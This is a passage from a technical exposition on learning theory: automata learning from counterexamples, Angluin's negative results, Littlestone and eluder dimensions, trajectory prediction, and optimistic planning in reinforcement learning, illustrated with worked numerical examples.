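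*A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021) replaces the table with a tree. Its algorithm, $L^{\#}$, records everything the learner has observed in the tree and looks for pairs of points that are *apart*, meaning that the same actions have given different results from each. At the gate, the two counterexamples already show that ε and gpp are apart, because gp opened the gate from ε but not from gpp.

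Versions of $L^*$ also exist for Mealy machines, which produce an output after every action and so resemble a simulator more closely than machines that give only a final yes or no do. The number of states is a bigger obstacle. Three independent ten-state devices form a machine with 1,000 states, which may take 999 counterexamples to learn as a whole but at most 27 if the learner can observe and learn each device separately. *A Detailed Account of Compositional Automata Learning through Alphabet Refinement* (2025) develops this component-by-component approach. In its setting, as in most practical work, the learner runs membership queries as tests on the real system and approximates equivalence queries with more tests.

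### Experiments without counterexamples

Experiments alone are not enough. An automaton with 22 states can describe a lock that opens only after one particular sequence of 20 presses on two buttons, but finding that sequence may take 1,048,575 attempts. Angluin showed that submitting models doesn't help either if the learner is told only whether each one is right, without a counterexample.

### Counterexamples without experiments

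Angluin (1990), in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries*, proved that a learner that has counterexamples but can't run experiments cannot identify every automaton with polynomially many queries, if it has to submit automata of polynomial size.

Her proof uses machines that compare blocks of bits. One such machine would be a lock that reads 100 pairs of blocks, each block 100 bits long. For each pair, it compares the two blocks at a single secret position, and it opens if all 100 comparisons match. There are $100^{100}$ such locks, and an automaton with 30,002 states can describe any one of them.

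If the learner submits an automaton with at most three million states, the adversary first looks for an input made of identical pairs on which the automaton stays closed. Every candidate lock opens on such an input, so this counterexample rules out none of them.

If there is no such input, the model opens whenever the blocks in every pair are identical. But it has too few states to store a whole block. There are $2^{100}$ possible first blocks and at most three million states, so more than $4 \times 10^{23}$ of these blocks must leave the model in the same state. Fewer than $4 \times 10^{23}$ blocks differ from any given block in at most 25 positions, so two of the blocks that lead to this state, $x$ and $y$, must differ in more than 25. The model therefore ends in the same state after $y$ followed by $x$ as after $x$ followed by $x$. The adversary repeats this for each pair and obtains an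 input on which the model opens, although the blocks in every pair differ in more than a quarter of their positions.

A candidate lock opens on this input only if none of its 100 secret positions falls on a difference. At most $(3/4)^{100}$ of the candidates, or about one in three trillion, meet this condition. The adversary says that the lock stays closed, which lets the learner rule out only those candidates. The learner therefore needs more than three trillion counterexamples in the worst case.

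Angluin calls such an input, together with the model's answer, an *approximate fingerprint*, because so few candidates share that answer. The warehouse floor was the extreme case, where only one candidate agreed when the model called a particular cell slippery. For $n$ pairs of $n$-bit blocks, the fraction of candidates that share the answer is at most $(3/4)^n$, which shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in $n$. The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP, and it still holds if the learner may submit nondeterministic automata, which can be much smaller than deterministic ones for the same behaviour.

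The lock is easy to learn with experiments. The learner starts from an input with identical pairs, which opens the lock, and flips half the bits in one block. If the lock stays closed, the secret position is among the flipped bits. Seven experiments locate it, so 700 are enough for all 100 pairs.

Angluin found approximate fingerprints in other classes too, including context-free grammars and rules of the form "the alarm sounds if all the conditions on any one of these lists hold". To learn an alarm rule with the help of experiments, the learner starts with a model in which the alarm never sounds, and a planner trying to avoid the alarm finds a situation in which it does. The learner then switches off the conditions present there one at a time, leaving each one off if the alarm keeps sounding. The conditions that remain form one of the lists, and the learner adds it to the model. With $t$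 lists drawn from $n$ conditions, this takes at most $t$ counterexamples and $tn$ experiments, or five counterexamples and 100 experiments for five lists and 20 conditions. Without the experiments, Angluin's theorem again rules out any polynomial bound for a learner that submits rules of this form.

### The vote that makes few mistakes

Majority vote seems to contradict the negative result, since it needs no experiments. To describe an automaton with $n$ states and $k$ actions, one chooses a next state for each of the $kn$ combinations of state and action, and an answer for each state. That makes $n^{kn} \cdot 2^n$ automata with a fixed starting state, so by the halving bound the vote makes at most

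$$kn \log_2 n + n$$

mistakes. For ten states and two actions, the bound is 76. Even this counts the same machine many times over, since renaming the states doesn't change its behaviour. A count that Chase and Freitag quote corrects for this and lowers the bound to 57. For the lock with 100 secret positions, the vote over all candidates makes at most 664 mistakes.

The two results are compatible because running all the candidates side by side and counting their votes takes an enormous finite-state machine. The fingerprint argument proves this for the lock. If the first vote could fit into three million states, the adversary would have a counterexample that ruled out at most one candidate in three trillion, but any counterexample to a majority vote rules out at least half. So the vote needs more than three million states, and in general the number is exponential in $n$.

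This also shows that more computing power would not be enough for the proper learner to succeed. Angluin notes that the majority vote would run efficiently if the learner could instantly count the solutions of hard combinatorial problems. But even if a proper learner could instantly solve every problem that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, it couldn't identify automata in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone, because it would still have to submit small automata, which have fingerprints.

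A planner can use any program as its simulator, not just a small automaton. But with ten states and two actions, the vote has to run about $10^{23}$ descriptions, and an efficient shortcut for the general case is unlikely. Angluin cites a result by Kearns and Valiant that predicting automata is as hard as computing certain cryptographic functions. An efficient learner without experiments would therefore break the cryptography that relies on those functions, even if its model weren't an automaton.

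### A bound that doesn't depend on the length of the plan

Chase and Freitag also conclude from the negative result that the dual Helly number $K$ cannot be polynomial in $n$ and the length of the inputs. This follows because proper learning from counterexamples takes at most $K \ln N$ of them for $N$ candidates, and for automata $\ln N$ is only of order $n \log n$. A list of answers that no $n$-state machine fits can therefore require checking a huge number of labels together to find a contradiction.

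The contradiction is much easier to expose when the false description is *complete*. If no $n$-state automaton fits such a description, the Myhill–Nerode theorem gives $n+1$ sequences that all need different states. Each pair of these sequences has a continuation that separates it, and two labels are enough to prove this, so $n(n+1)$ labels expose the contradiction.

With experiments, the learner can use this smaller number. Chase and Freitag's learner follows the steps of their $K^L$ proof, but it runs experiments to find a subclass of lower dimension that contains the target, instead of trying such subclasses one after another. When the complete description it would submit fits no $n$-state automaton, at least one of $n(n+1)$ answers in it must be false. The learner tests all but one of them, and if those are all true, the last must be false.

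The learner needs on the order of $n \log n$ equivalence queries and $n^3 \log n$ experiments, however long the counterexamples are. Maass and Turan had listed as open whether the total number of queries can be polynomial in $n$ alone, and this result shows that it can. They also noted that any method needs at least on the order of $n \log n$ queries in the worst case.

In practice, Rivest and Schapire's older method is better. For ten states and two actions, Chase and Freitag's argument gives a bound of 6,214 queries, up to 57 of them answered with counterexamples. Rivest and Schapire's method receives at most nine counterexamples, and its total number of queries would exceed 6,214 only if the counterexamples were more than $2^{660}$ steps long. Their method also doesn't require computing a Littlestone dimension.

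## A simulator tested only along its own trajectories

In the games so far, the adversary could follow one input with any other. Many simulators are tested less severely. For example, when a simulator runs alongside a machine and predicts its state one second ahead, each test starts where the last one ended, so the adversary can't jump straight to the input that the simulator handles worst. This restriction can reduce an endless series of counterexamples to one.

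*The Complexity of Sequential Prediction in Dynamical Systems* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) studies this version of the game. Each member of the class $H$ maps a state to the next state, and the target $c$ is a member of $H$. The adversary picks a starting state $x_0$ and shows it to the learner. In round $t$, the learner predicts the next state from everything it has seen, and the adversary then reveals the true one, $x_t = c(x_{t-1})$. The learner makes a mistake if its prediction differs from $x_t$. Once $x_0$ and $c$ are fixed, they determine every later state, so the adversary has no further choices.

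An example with a hidden cut-off shows the effect. The state is a number from 0 to 1, and the cut-off $a$ is strictly between 0 and 1. At each step the state becomes 1 if it is at least $a$, and 0 otherwise. If the adversary could choose every input, this would be the beam problem again, with an infinite Littlestone dimension and a mistake in every round.

Now suppose the system starts at 0.5 and runs by itself. The learner predicts 0, but the state becomes 1. This mistake shows that the cut-off is at most 0.5. But every model in the class sends 1 to 1 and 0 to 0, so the system stays at 1 and the learner is never wrong again. The cut-off could still be 0.5 or 0.01, for example, so the simulator may be wrong about most of the states below 0.5.

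### Trajectory trees

In a mistake tree, the adversary asks a new question at every node. In a trajectory tree, the answer to one question is the next question. The root is the starting state, and the two children of each node are states that could come next. The class shatters the tree if, for every path, some model produces that whole run of states. For the cut-off example, a tree of depth 2 looks like this:

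```
                 0.5
              /       \
             0         1
            / \       / \
           0   0     1   1
```

A node's two children may carry the same state, because a system may take many predictable steps before an uncertain one. The tree's depth therefore no longer gives the number of mistakes. Raman and colleagues instead count the nodes on each path whose two children carry different states. The smallest such count over all paths is the tree's *branching factor*, which is 1 here. The *evolution complexity* $C_T(H)$ is the largest branching factor of any shattered trajectory tree of depth $T$.

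They proved that the best deterministic learner makes exactly $C_T(H)$ mistakes over $T$ steps in the worst case. Tossing coins can at most halve the expected number. For the lower bound, the adversary walks down the best tree just as it would a mistake tree. For the upper bound, the learner uses a relative of the Standard Optimal Algorithm:

1. Group the surviving models by the next state they predict.
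2. If they all agree, predict that state.
3. Otherwise, compute each group's evolution complexity over the remaining steps, using only trees that start at the state the group predicts. Predict the state whose group has the largest value.
4. When the true state appears, keep only the group that predicted it.

The proof tracks the evolution complexity of the surviving models, measured from the current state. As with the Littlestone dimension, two groups of these models can't both have the full complexity, because their trees would combine into one with a larger branching factor. Each mistake therefore lowers the complexity by at least one. A correct prediction can't raise it, because two copies of any tree that starts at the new state could be attached under the old state.

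A learner built for Littlestone's game can also play this one by treating each state as an input and the next state as its answer, so $C_T(H)$ is at most the Littlestone dimension. In the cut-off example, restricting the adversary to a trajectory reduces the count from infinity to one.

### Linear systems and networks of switches

Suppose the state is a list of $n$ whole numbers, and each step multiplies it by an unknown matrix $W$ of whole numbers. The rank of $W$ is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. If the learner knows that the rank is at most $r$, with $r < n$, the worst case over more than $r$ steps is exactly $r+1$ mistakes.

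With rank 1, the first step puts the state on a fixed line, and every later step multiplies it by the same number. The learner can therefore make at most two mistakes, one on the first step and one on the multiplier. For higher ranks, if the current state is a linear combination of earlier states, the next state is the same combination of the states that followed them, so the learner can predict it. After the first prediction, the learner can err only when the current state is not such a combination. Every state after the start lies in a space of dimension at most $r$, so this happens at most $r$ times.

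An adversary that can choose any input can force many more mistakes on this class. With $n = 1{,}000$ and rank 1, it can ask about each coordinate direction in turn and force 1,000 mistakes, compared with two along a trajectory.

Biologists use a similar model for genes, called a Boolean network, in which each of $n$ genes is on or off. Suppose each gene has its own unknown list of genes, and is on at the next step exactly when an odd number of the genes on that list are on now. This is a linear system modulo 2, and Raman and colleagues showed that the worst case over at least $n$ steps is exactly $n$ mistakes. For 100 genes there are $2^{10{,}000}$ possible networks, so the halving bound is 10,000 mistakes, but the worst case is only 100. This lower number comes from the linear structure and not from the trajectory, since the same argument about combinations also limits an adversary free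 to choose any state to $n$ mistakes.

If a gene instead turns on whenever *at least one* gene on its list is on, the known bounds are further apart, at $n$ and $n^2$. Raman and colleagues conjecture that the true value is proportional to $n$.

### Counterexamples that never stop but become rare

In Littlestone's game, the worst-case number of mistakes either has a uniform bound or grows by one in every round. Along a trajectory, it can grow at any rate in between. The proof uses a construction that we can picture as a counter with a lamp. Each step raises the counter by one and turns the lamp red or green. For readings in some set $S$, the class allows either colour next, and for all other readings the lamp turns green. The learner cannot predict any unknown colour from the others, and it meets each one at most once because the counter never repeats a reading. The worst-case number of mistakes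 over $T$ steps is the largest number of members of $S$ among any $T$ consecutive readings.

| Readings with an unknown next colour | Mistakes in 1,000 steps | Mistakes in 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Powers of two | 10 | 20 |
| Squares, including 0 | 32 | 1,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

With the powers of two, no uniform bound exists, and for any deterministic learner some target produces counterexamples forever. But a learner that makes 20 mistakes in a million steps may be good enough for most purposes, and classifying learners only by whether their mistakes are finite or infinite would miss that.

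A constant bound exists exactly when the *branching dimension* is finite. This dimension is the largest branching factor of any shattered trajectory tree, whatever its depth. It is 1 for the cut-off example and $r+1$ for the linear systems, but infinite for the counter with powers of two.

A trajectory can also show its states in an unhelpful order. Imagine a building in which room $k$ leads to rooms $2k$ and $2k+1$, and the target is one endless route that starts in room 1. From any room off the route, the robot goes to a dead end. If the robot follows the route from the start, the learner may make a mistake at every step. Yet a single room far along the route would reveal all the turns before it. For example, the only way to reach room 1,000 is through rooms 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 62, 125, 250 and 500. This class is therefore easy to learn from random examples. The counter with powers of two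 is the opposite case, because no learner can master it from random examples, but a learner makes few mistakes on it along a trajectory.

### When the truth lies outside the class

If the target is outside the class, a learner can receive endless counterexamples even when the class has only one model. Suppose that model predicts that a machine never changes state, but the machine switches between two states at every step. Every step refutes the model, and the version space is empty after the first. An improper learner could predict the switching, but an adversary whose answers don't have to fit any model can contradict every prediction a deterministic learner makes.

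What can still have a useful bound is the regret, which is the learner's mistakes minus those of the best model in the class. In the one-model case, a learner that always submits the model has zero regret, however often it is wrong. *Markovian regret* scores each model one step at a time, always starting from the true current state. For a class with at least two models and Littlestone dimension $L$, Raman and colleagues proved that the best achievable expected Markovian regret lies between

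$$\max\left\{\frac{L}{18},\ \frac{\sqrt{T}}{16\sqrt{3}}\right\} \quad\text{and}\quad L + \sqrt{T\,L\log T}.$$

With $L = 10$ and a million steps, the upper bound is about 12,000 (using natural logarithms), so the learner's error rate would be at most about 1.2 percentage points higher than the best model's.

If $L$ is infinite, the regret can grow in proportion to $T$, as it does in the cut-off example. The adversary can escape the trajectory and choose its inputs freely by "giving up" every other round, as Raman and colleagues put it. When the state is 0 or 1, every model predicts that it will stay there, so the adversary makes them all wrong by moving it to a random point among the cut-offs still possible. The adversary then tosses a coin to decide whether the next state is 0 or 1, and some cut-off still fits all the tosses so far. Over 1,000 steps, the best model is wrong only about the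 500 jumps. The learner is wrong about the jumps too, which add nothing to its regret because the best model also gets them wrong. But it is also wrong about half of the 500 coin tosses on average, so its expected regret is 250.

*Flow regret* removes this refund. It compares the learner with the whole trajectory that a model would produce from $x_0$ without any correction along the way. In the cut-off example, there are only two such trajectories, all zeros or all ones after the start, and a standard weighting method keeps the regret to the order of $\sqrt{T}$. In general, if the class allows at most $K$ different next states from any one state, the best achievable flow regret lies between

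$$\frac{C_T(H)}{2} \quad\text{and}\quad C_T(H) + \sqrt{C_T(H)\,T\,\ln\frac{KT}{C_T(H)}}.$$

The condition on $K$ matters, as one class with unlimited $K$ shows. Every third state in this class contains a full description of the model that produced it, so a learner makes at most three mistakes if the target is in the class. If the target can be outside the class, an adversary can leave out the descriptions and force a regret of at least $T/6$.

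Flow regret is also easier to keep low because the standard is lower. A model can get nearly all its one-step predictions right and still have a poor trajectory, because one early error can make it drift away from reality. Matching that trajectory may not require much accuracy.

### Restarts, drivers and rarely visited states

The theory describes a system that runs by itself. A robot that always follows the same policy forms such a system with its surroundings, but a planner that chooses new actions after each correction changes the trajectory. *Evolution complexity* doesn't cover that case. It also requires the learner to see the full state, which the robot at the token-operated gate could not do. Raman and colleagues leave open what happens if the learner may submit only models from the class.

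Restarts alone let the adversary choose states freely again. If someone resets the cut-off system to a new state after every step, the game becomes the beam problem again, and 1,000 resets can produce 1,000 mistakes. Laboratories routinely reset their robots, so a bound for one long run may be of little use for a series of short ones.

*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) analyses a game with restarts. An unknown rule extends a string by one symbol at a time, as a language model does, and the adversary chooses a new starting string in each round. The learner must predict the result after $M$ steps. If it then sees the whole run, it makes at most $L$ mistakes, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class of one-step rules. This bound does not depend on $M$, so with $L = 10$ the learner mispredicts at most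 ten runs, even if each has ten million steps.

The learner predicts the entire run at once. For each possible run, it considers the hypotheses in the version space that predict that run, and it chooses the run whose hypotheses have the largest Littlestone dimension. Two different runs must differ at some step, so by the same tree-joining argument, their sets of hypotheses can't both have the full dimension of the version space. Each wrong prediction therefore lowers the version space's dimension, even if the predicted run contains thousands of wrong symbols. This suits a planner, which also relies on whole predicted runs.

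If the learner sees only the last symbol instead of the whole run, the bound rises to the order of $L \log(LM)$, and Doron-Arad and colleagues found classes for which this logarithmic growth is unavoidable. If the Littlestone dimension is infinite, whether a class can be learned may depend on the length of the run. One of their classes has nothing to learn for runs of 5, 7 or 9 steps but is unlearnable for runs of 6, 8 or 10, even if the learner sees every step.

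At each step, the predictors in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) also receive an outside input symbol, which could stand for an action. The paper separates out the "true" mistakes, in which the predicted state was right before the step and wrong after it. These correspond to the first wrong prediction in an exploit.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) deals with influences that no model can predict. Physics limits how quickly a car can speed up, but it doesn't determine when the driver will press the pedal. Each model therefore gives a *set* of possible next states, and so does the learner. The learner's set is correct if it contains what happens and includes nothing that the true model rules out. Up to logarithmic factors, the worst-case number of mistakes over $N$ rounds is constant, proportional to $\sqrt{N}$, or proportional to $N$.

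A learner can make many more mistakes in Kosoy's setting than in the ordinary one. With $n$ models it can make $n-1$ mistakes, whereas halving would make at most $\log_2 n$ if each model gave a single answer. One reason is that observations can't show the learner that the set of outcomes it allows is too wide. If it allows for a car that accelerates impossibly fast, no observation of a real car will contradict it. A planner could still choose a plan that depends on that acceleration, and the plan would fail.

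For systems with continuous states, researchers often measure the average error instead of counting mistakes. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) weights the error at each state by how often the system visits that state in the long run, so errors in rarely visited states hardly affect the average. This measure suits a forecaster who only watches the system, but it can hide errors that matter to a planner, who may steer the system into those states.

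## A planner that exploits whatever the data have not ruled out

A planner may steer a system into rarely visited states because the model overestimates the reward there. Refitting the model to all the data after each failed run takat most $N-1$ corrections when there are $N$ candidate models, but for most simulators $N$ is extremely large or infinite. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2013) introduced the *eluder dimension*, a measure that often gives a much better bound. It is named after an imaginary opponent who tries to keep showing the learner poorly understood inputs for as long as possible.

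An input $x$ *depends* on earlier inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ if every pair of hypotheses that agrees on all of them also agrees on $x$. Otherwise, $x$ is *independent* of them, and the earlier answers may not determine the answer at $x$. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which each is independent of those before it.

### Why refitting comes to an end

Suppose a consistent learner has received the counterexamples $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ and submits a model $h_t$ that gets all of them right. The next counterexample is an input $x_t$ on which $h_t$ and the target $c$ differ. Since $h_t$ and $c$ both belong to the class and agree on every earlier counterexample, $x_t$ is independent of the earlier ones. This is true in every round, so the number of counterexamples can't exceed the eluder dimension.

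Each new model must get every old counterexample right, but the learner can pick any model that fits the data, and the planner can pursue any goal. A network fine-tuned only on its latest failure may repeat an earlier one, and the planner can then exploit the same error again.

*Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which one of the two hypotheses is always the target. In that version, the eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of inputs $x_i$ and models $f_i$ such that each $f_i$ is right on the earlier inputs and wrong on $x_i$. If the fitting procedure returns $f_1$, $f_2$ and so on in order, an adversary can reply with $x_1$, $x_2$ and so on to the end of the sequence. The bound is therefore exact, and the eluder dimension is the worst-case number of counterexamples for refitting when nobody controls which fitting model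 the procedure returns.

It can't be smaller than the Littlestone dimension, since no learner beats that in the worst case, but it can be far larger:

| Class | Littlestone dimension | Eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| One slippery cell among 1,000 | 1 | 999 |
| A cut-off on a grid of 1,000 loads | 9 | 1,000 |
| A real-valued cut-off | infinite | infinite |
| A weighted sum of 10 features, weights unknown | 10 | 10 |
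| Whether an odd number of switches is on, in an unknown subset of 100 | 100 | 100 |

On the warehouse floor, each report of a normal cell leaves it uncertain whether the next cell is flawed, until only one cell remains. Russo and Van Roy give the dimension for $n$ cells as $n$, which is right if the floor may have no flaw. Otherwise it is $n-1$.

For the weighted sum, as for the linear systems on a trajectory, earlier answers fix the answer to any linear combination of earlier inputs. Each correction must therefore come from an input that is linearly independent of the earlier ones, and with $d$ features there can be at most $d$ such inputs. Li and colleagues use the same argument, with arithmetic modulo 2, for the switches. That class has $2^{100}$ members, yet careless refitting ends after at most 100 corrections, the same guarantee as for a majority vote over all of them.

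### Two patterns behind every long run

The slippery cell and the cut-off turn out to be the only two basic causes of a large eluder dimension. Li and colleagues measure the first with the *star number*. This is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains, for each input, a model that is wrong there and right on all the others. The *threshold dimension* is the length of the longest threshold pattern. If $m$ is the larger of the two numbers, both measured against the same target, then

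$$m \leq \text{eluder dimension} \leq 4^m.$$

The proof of the upper bound takes a long run of counterexamples $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and the models $f_1, f_2, \dots$ that they refuted. Each $f_i$ is right on the inputs before $x_i$ and wrong on $x_i$, but may be right or wrong on later ones. Let each round be a point, with a line joining every pair of rounds $i < j$, red if $f_i$ is right on $x_j$ and blue if it is wrong. Ramsey's theorem guarantees that among $4^k$ points there are $k$ joined only by lines of one colour. If the colour is red, each of those $k$ models is wrong on its own input and right on the other $k-1$, like a model that puts the slippery cell in the wrong place. If it is blue, each model is right on the earlier inputs and wrong on its own and all later ones, which is a threshold pattern.

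A run of about a million counterexamples therefore contains ten that form one of the two patterns. A bound exponential in $m$, such as $4^m$, is unavoidable in general, because Li and colleagues found classes whose eluder dimension is exponential in $m$. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the same equivalence for classes of policies, which choose actions instead of predicting outcomes. The eluder dimension of such a class is finite exactly when both other numbers are.

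*Sign-Rank, Index, and List Replicability* (2026) gives a newer description of the eluder dimension that is closer to how a model gets filled in. It shows that the dimension equals, up to an additive constant, the *height* of the class. The height is the length of the longest chain of partial models, each extending the one before, that ends in a complete member of the class.

Eluder sequences also affect refitting when the data are random. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), which allows noisy labels, the extra error of a best-fitting model shrinks exponentially with the number of examples $n$ if the class is finite. If the best model in the class is the centre of an infinite eluder sequence, the extra error can't be guaranteed to shrink faster than about $1/\sqrt{n}$.

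### Tolerances and noise

A refitted simulator rarely reproduces old measurements exactly. So Russo and Van Roy call an input $\varepsilon$-independent of earlier inputs if two hypotheses can differ on it by more than $\varepsilon$ even though their squared differences on the earlier inputs sum to at most $\varepsilon^2$. The argument for exact refitting still works if the learner keeps its total squared error on old counterexamples within $\varepsilon^2$ and only errors above $\varepsilon$ count as new counterexamples.

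For a linear function of $d$ features, let the vector of weights have length at most $S$ and the feature vectors length at most 1. Russo and Van Roy proved that the dimension at tolerance $\varepsilon$ is at most

$$3d\,\frac{e}{e-1}\,\ln\!\left(3 + 3\left(\frac{2S}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\right) + 1.$$

With $d = 10$, $S = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the squared term is 400, the logarithm is about 7.09, and the bound is about 338. Exact refitting would need at most 10 corrections.

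Part of that increase comes from the proof, which tracks a determinant that measures how thoroughly the inputs so far have covered the ten directions. Each independent input multiplies the determinant by at least 1.5, but this exponential growth can't last long because the inputs have limited length. Solving the resulting inequality numerically gives about 225, and simplifying the bound into a formula adds the rest. Some growth is unavoidable, though, since Li and colleagues include a proof that the dimension is at least of order $d \ln(S/\varepsilon)$.

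The dimension is much larger for a single artificial neuron than for linear functions. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum plus a constant and outputs the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. Its settings can make the output zero everywhere except for a small bump near one direction. When the input has many coordinates, exponentially many of these bumps can fit without overlapping, and each possible position acts like another cell on the warehouse floor. Li and colleagues proved that the dimension is at least $(R/4\varepsilon)^{d/2}$, where $R$ limits the size of the neuron's settings. For $d = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 9,765,625, while the formula for linear functions gives about 556 at the same tolerance.

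Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, proved a lower bound on the dimension of logistic models, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. The bound grows exponentially with the size of the weights, but its constants make it weak at ordinary sizes. With 43,001 features and weights of total length 43,000, it guarantees a dimension of only about 5,500. More usefully, they found that the dimension stays close to $d$, up to a logarithm, among models that are already near the truth. Their bound on the total loss still has an exponential term, but it covers only the one-time loss from getting near the truth.

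Noise in the observations weakens the bound more than a tolerance does, because one measurement no longer determines the answer. Russo and Van Roy keep every model whose predictions are close enough to the best fit, and count how often the planner can pick an input on which the remaining models differ by more than $\varepsilon$. With a million candidates, noise of size 0.1 and a tolerance of 0.1, this count is at most about 590 times the eluder dimension, with 98% probability.

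*Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (Wu, He and Gu, 2023) bounds the number of runs that fall more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible, for every $\varepsilon$ at once. The bound grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ about quadruples it. The agent's plans approach the optimum, but there is no last correction to wait for.

### Planning with the most hopeful survivor

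So far the planner has used whichever model the learner supplied. Suppose it instead searches all the surviving simulators and picks the plan with the highest reward that any of them predicts. If every prediction along the plan comes true, the run earns the predicted reward. The true simulator is among the survivors, so no plan can earn more, and the run was optimal. If some prediction fails, the first failure is a counterexample independent of all the earlier ones. The number of runs that fall short of the optimum is therefore at most the eluder dimension.

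Wen and Van Roy (2013), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Deterministic Systems with Value Function Generalization*, proved a version that doesn't need a simulator. Their hypotheses are value functions, which give the best total reward obtainable after taking a particular action in a particular state at a particular time. The algorithm, *optimistic constraint propagation*, works in episodes of fixed length:

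1. In each state, find the highest value that any surviving hypothesis gives to each action, and take the action with the highest one.
2. After the episode, use the observed rewards and states to put upper and lower limits on the value of each action taken.
3. Discard the hypotheses that violate those limits, and start the next episode.

Each episode either earns the maximum reward or lowers the eluder dimension of the set of value functions still consistent with the data. In some episodes, the agent takes at least one action whose value the earlier findings did not determine. After the last such action, it knows the values of the actions it takes and chooses the best ones, so the total reward from that last undetermined action onward is exactly that action's value. The agent therefore learns an exact value at an input independent of the earlier ones. In every other episode, each action taken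 had a known value at least as high as the most optimistic estimate for the alternatives, so the whole episode was optimal.

Wen and Van Roy illustrate the benefit with a chain of 50 states, in which the agent moves one state left or right at each step. Only the last state gives a reward, and an episode is just long enough to reach it and collect the reward, so the agent has to move right 49 times in a row. An agent that picks actions at random needs an average of $2^{49}$ episodes (about $5.63 \times 10^{14}$) to get its first reward. Several standard exploration methods do no better, because all their value estimates stay at zero until then.

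Suppose the agent knows the layout but not which of two buttons moves it right in each of the first 49 states. There are $2^{49}$ possible simulators. The optimistic planner picks one in which its presses lead to the end. At the first state where this guess is wrong, the agent moves left, or stays put if it is at the start, and the episode earns nothing. The agent then knows the correct button for that state. Each failure therefore comes from a different state, so at most 49 episodes fail.

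Seeing where the run went wrong makes the difference. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, adapted the eluder dimension to different kinds of feedback on a hidden solution of $L$ steps with $s$ options at each step. The bounds are on the order of:

| What the learner hears | Bound | With 49 steps and two buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | $s^L$ | $5.63 \times 10^{14}$ |
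| Where the first mistake is | $sL$ | 98 |
| The correction of the first mistake | $L$ | 49 |
| The full solution | constant | constant |

With only two buttons, the position of the first mistake determines its correction, so the agent on the chain manages with 49.

In Wen and Van Roy's experiment, the hypotheses were weighted sums of 20 features at each of 50 time steps, so the theorem limited the number of suboptimal episodes to 1,000. The agent learned to reach the end after about 900 episodes. However, Wen and Van Roy had included the true value function among the features, which guaranteed that the setting was realizable.

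If no hypothesis is exactly right, the guarantee weakens quickly as episodes get longer. Wen and Van Roy studied classes of functions that sort situations into $K$ groups and give each group a single value. If the best such function is off by at most $\rho$, the planner loses more than $2\rho H(H+1)$ in at most $K$ episodes of length $H$. With $H = 50$ and an error of 0.0001, the bound allows a loss of 0.51 in every episode, about half the reward on the chain.

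The effect is milder for single actions. *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) covers rewards within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function. For ten features and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, its theorem guarantees an action whose reward is within about 0.31 of the best after at most 207 trials.

### The price of finding the best plan

In the million-door example, the majority vote makes at most one mistake but never gets the agent out of the room. The optimistic planner gets the agent out, but it may try 999,999 locked doors first, and no other method has a better worst case. More generally, Wen and Van Roy proved that for any number $K$ there is a class of eluder dimension $K$ on which every agent has at least $K$ suboptimal episodes.

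On other classes, optimism is wasteful. Suppose the task is to find the heaviest load the beam can hold, in whole kilograms up to 1,000, and the answer is 10. An optimistic planner tries 1,000 kg, then 999, and so on, breaking 990 beams before it finds the answer. The cautious learner that halves its limit after each failure breaks at most seven, but may settle for about half the load the beam could carry. An agent willing to test loads in the middle of the range would find the exact limit in ten tests. A planner that only carries out the plan it ranks highest would not make some of those tests, because they aren't attempts at the best plan.

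The eluder dimension is therefore accurate for the doors but about a hundred times too high for the beam. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim and Pacchiano, 2025) proves that no combinatorial dimension, in a standard sense of the term, determines when a learner can find the best action, even for finite classes, so a cleverer dimension wouldn't fix this.

### When the exploits stop

The loop ends when the planner's top-ranked plan earns the reward the model predicted. This confirms the prediction for that plan, but the model may still be wrong elsewhere. Exploits are one-sided counterexamples because a planner chooses what the model overrates and avoids what it underrates. Suppose a model wrongly shows a short tunnel as blocked but is otherwise correct. The robot always takes the longer route and arrives when predicted. The model fits all the data, so refitting never changes it.

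An optimistic planner would try the tunnel as long as one surviving simulator had it open, so its final plan is optimal for the current goal, though errors that don't affect that goal can remain. Suppose the reward on the chain is ten steps from the start instead of at the end. After at most ten failures the agent collects it every time, but it still has no data on the other 39 buttons. If someone then moves the reward to the end, up to 39 more episodes can fail.

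A new goal can start the exploits again, but the total is still at most 49. Each counterexample is independent of the earlier ones whatever goal led to it, so the eluder dimension limits the number of exploits across all goals combined. This is a good reason to keep the old counterexamples when the task changes.

### Correcting the reward instead of the model

A similar count applies when the agent knows how the world works but not what people want. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. Each task has its own stated reward, such as completing a parallel park, but the person also has unstated preferences that apply to every task, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. If the agent proposes a policy that falls more than $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible on the stated reward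 and unstated preferences combined, the person is surprised and demonstrates the right behaviour.

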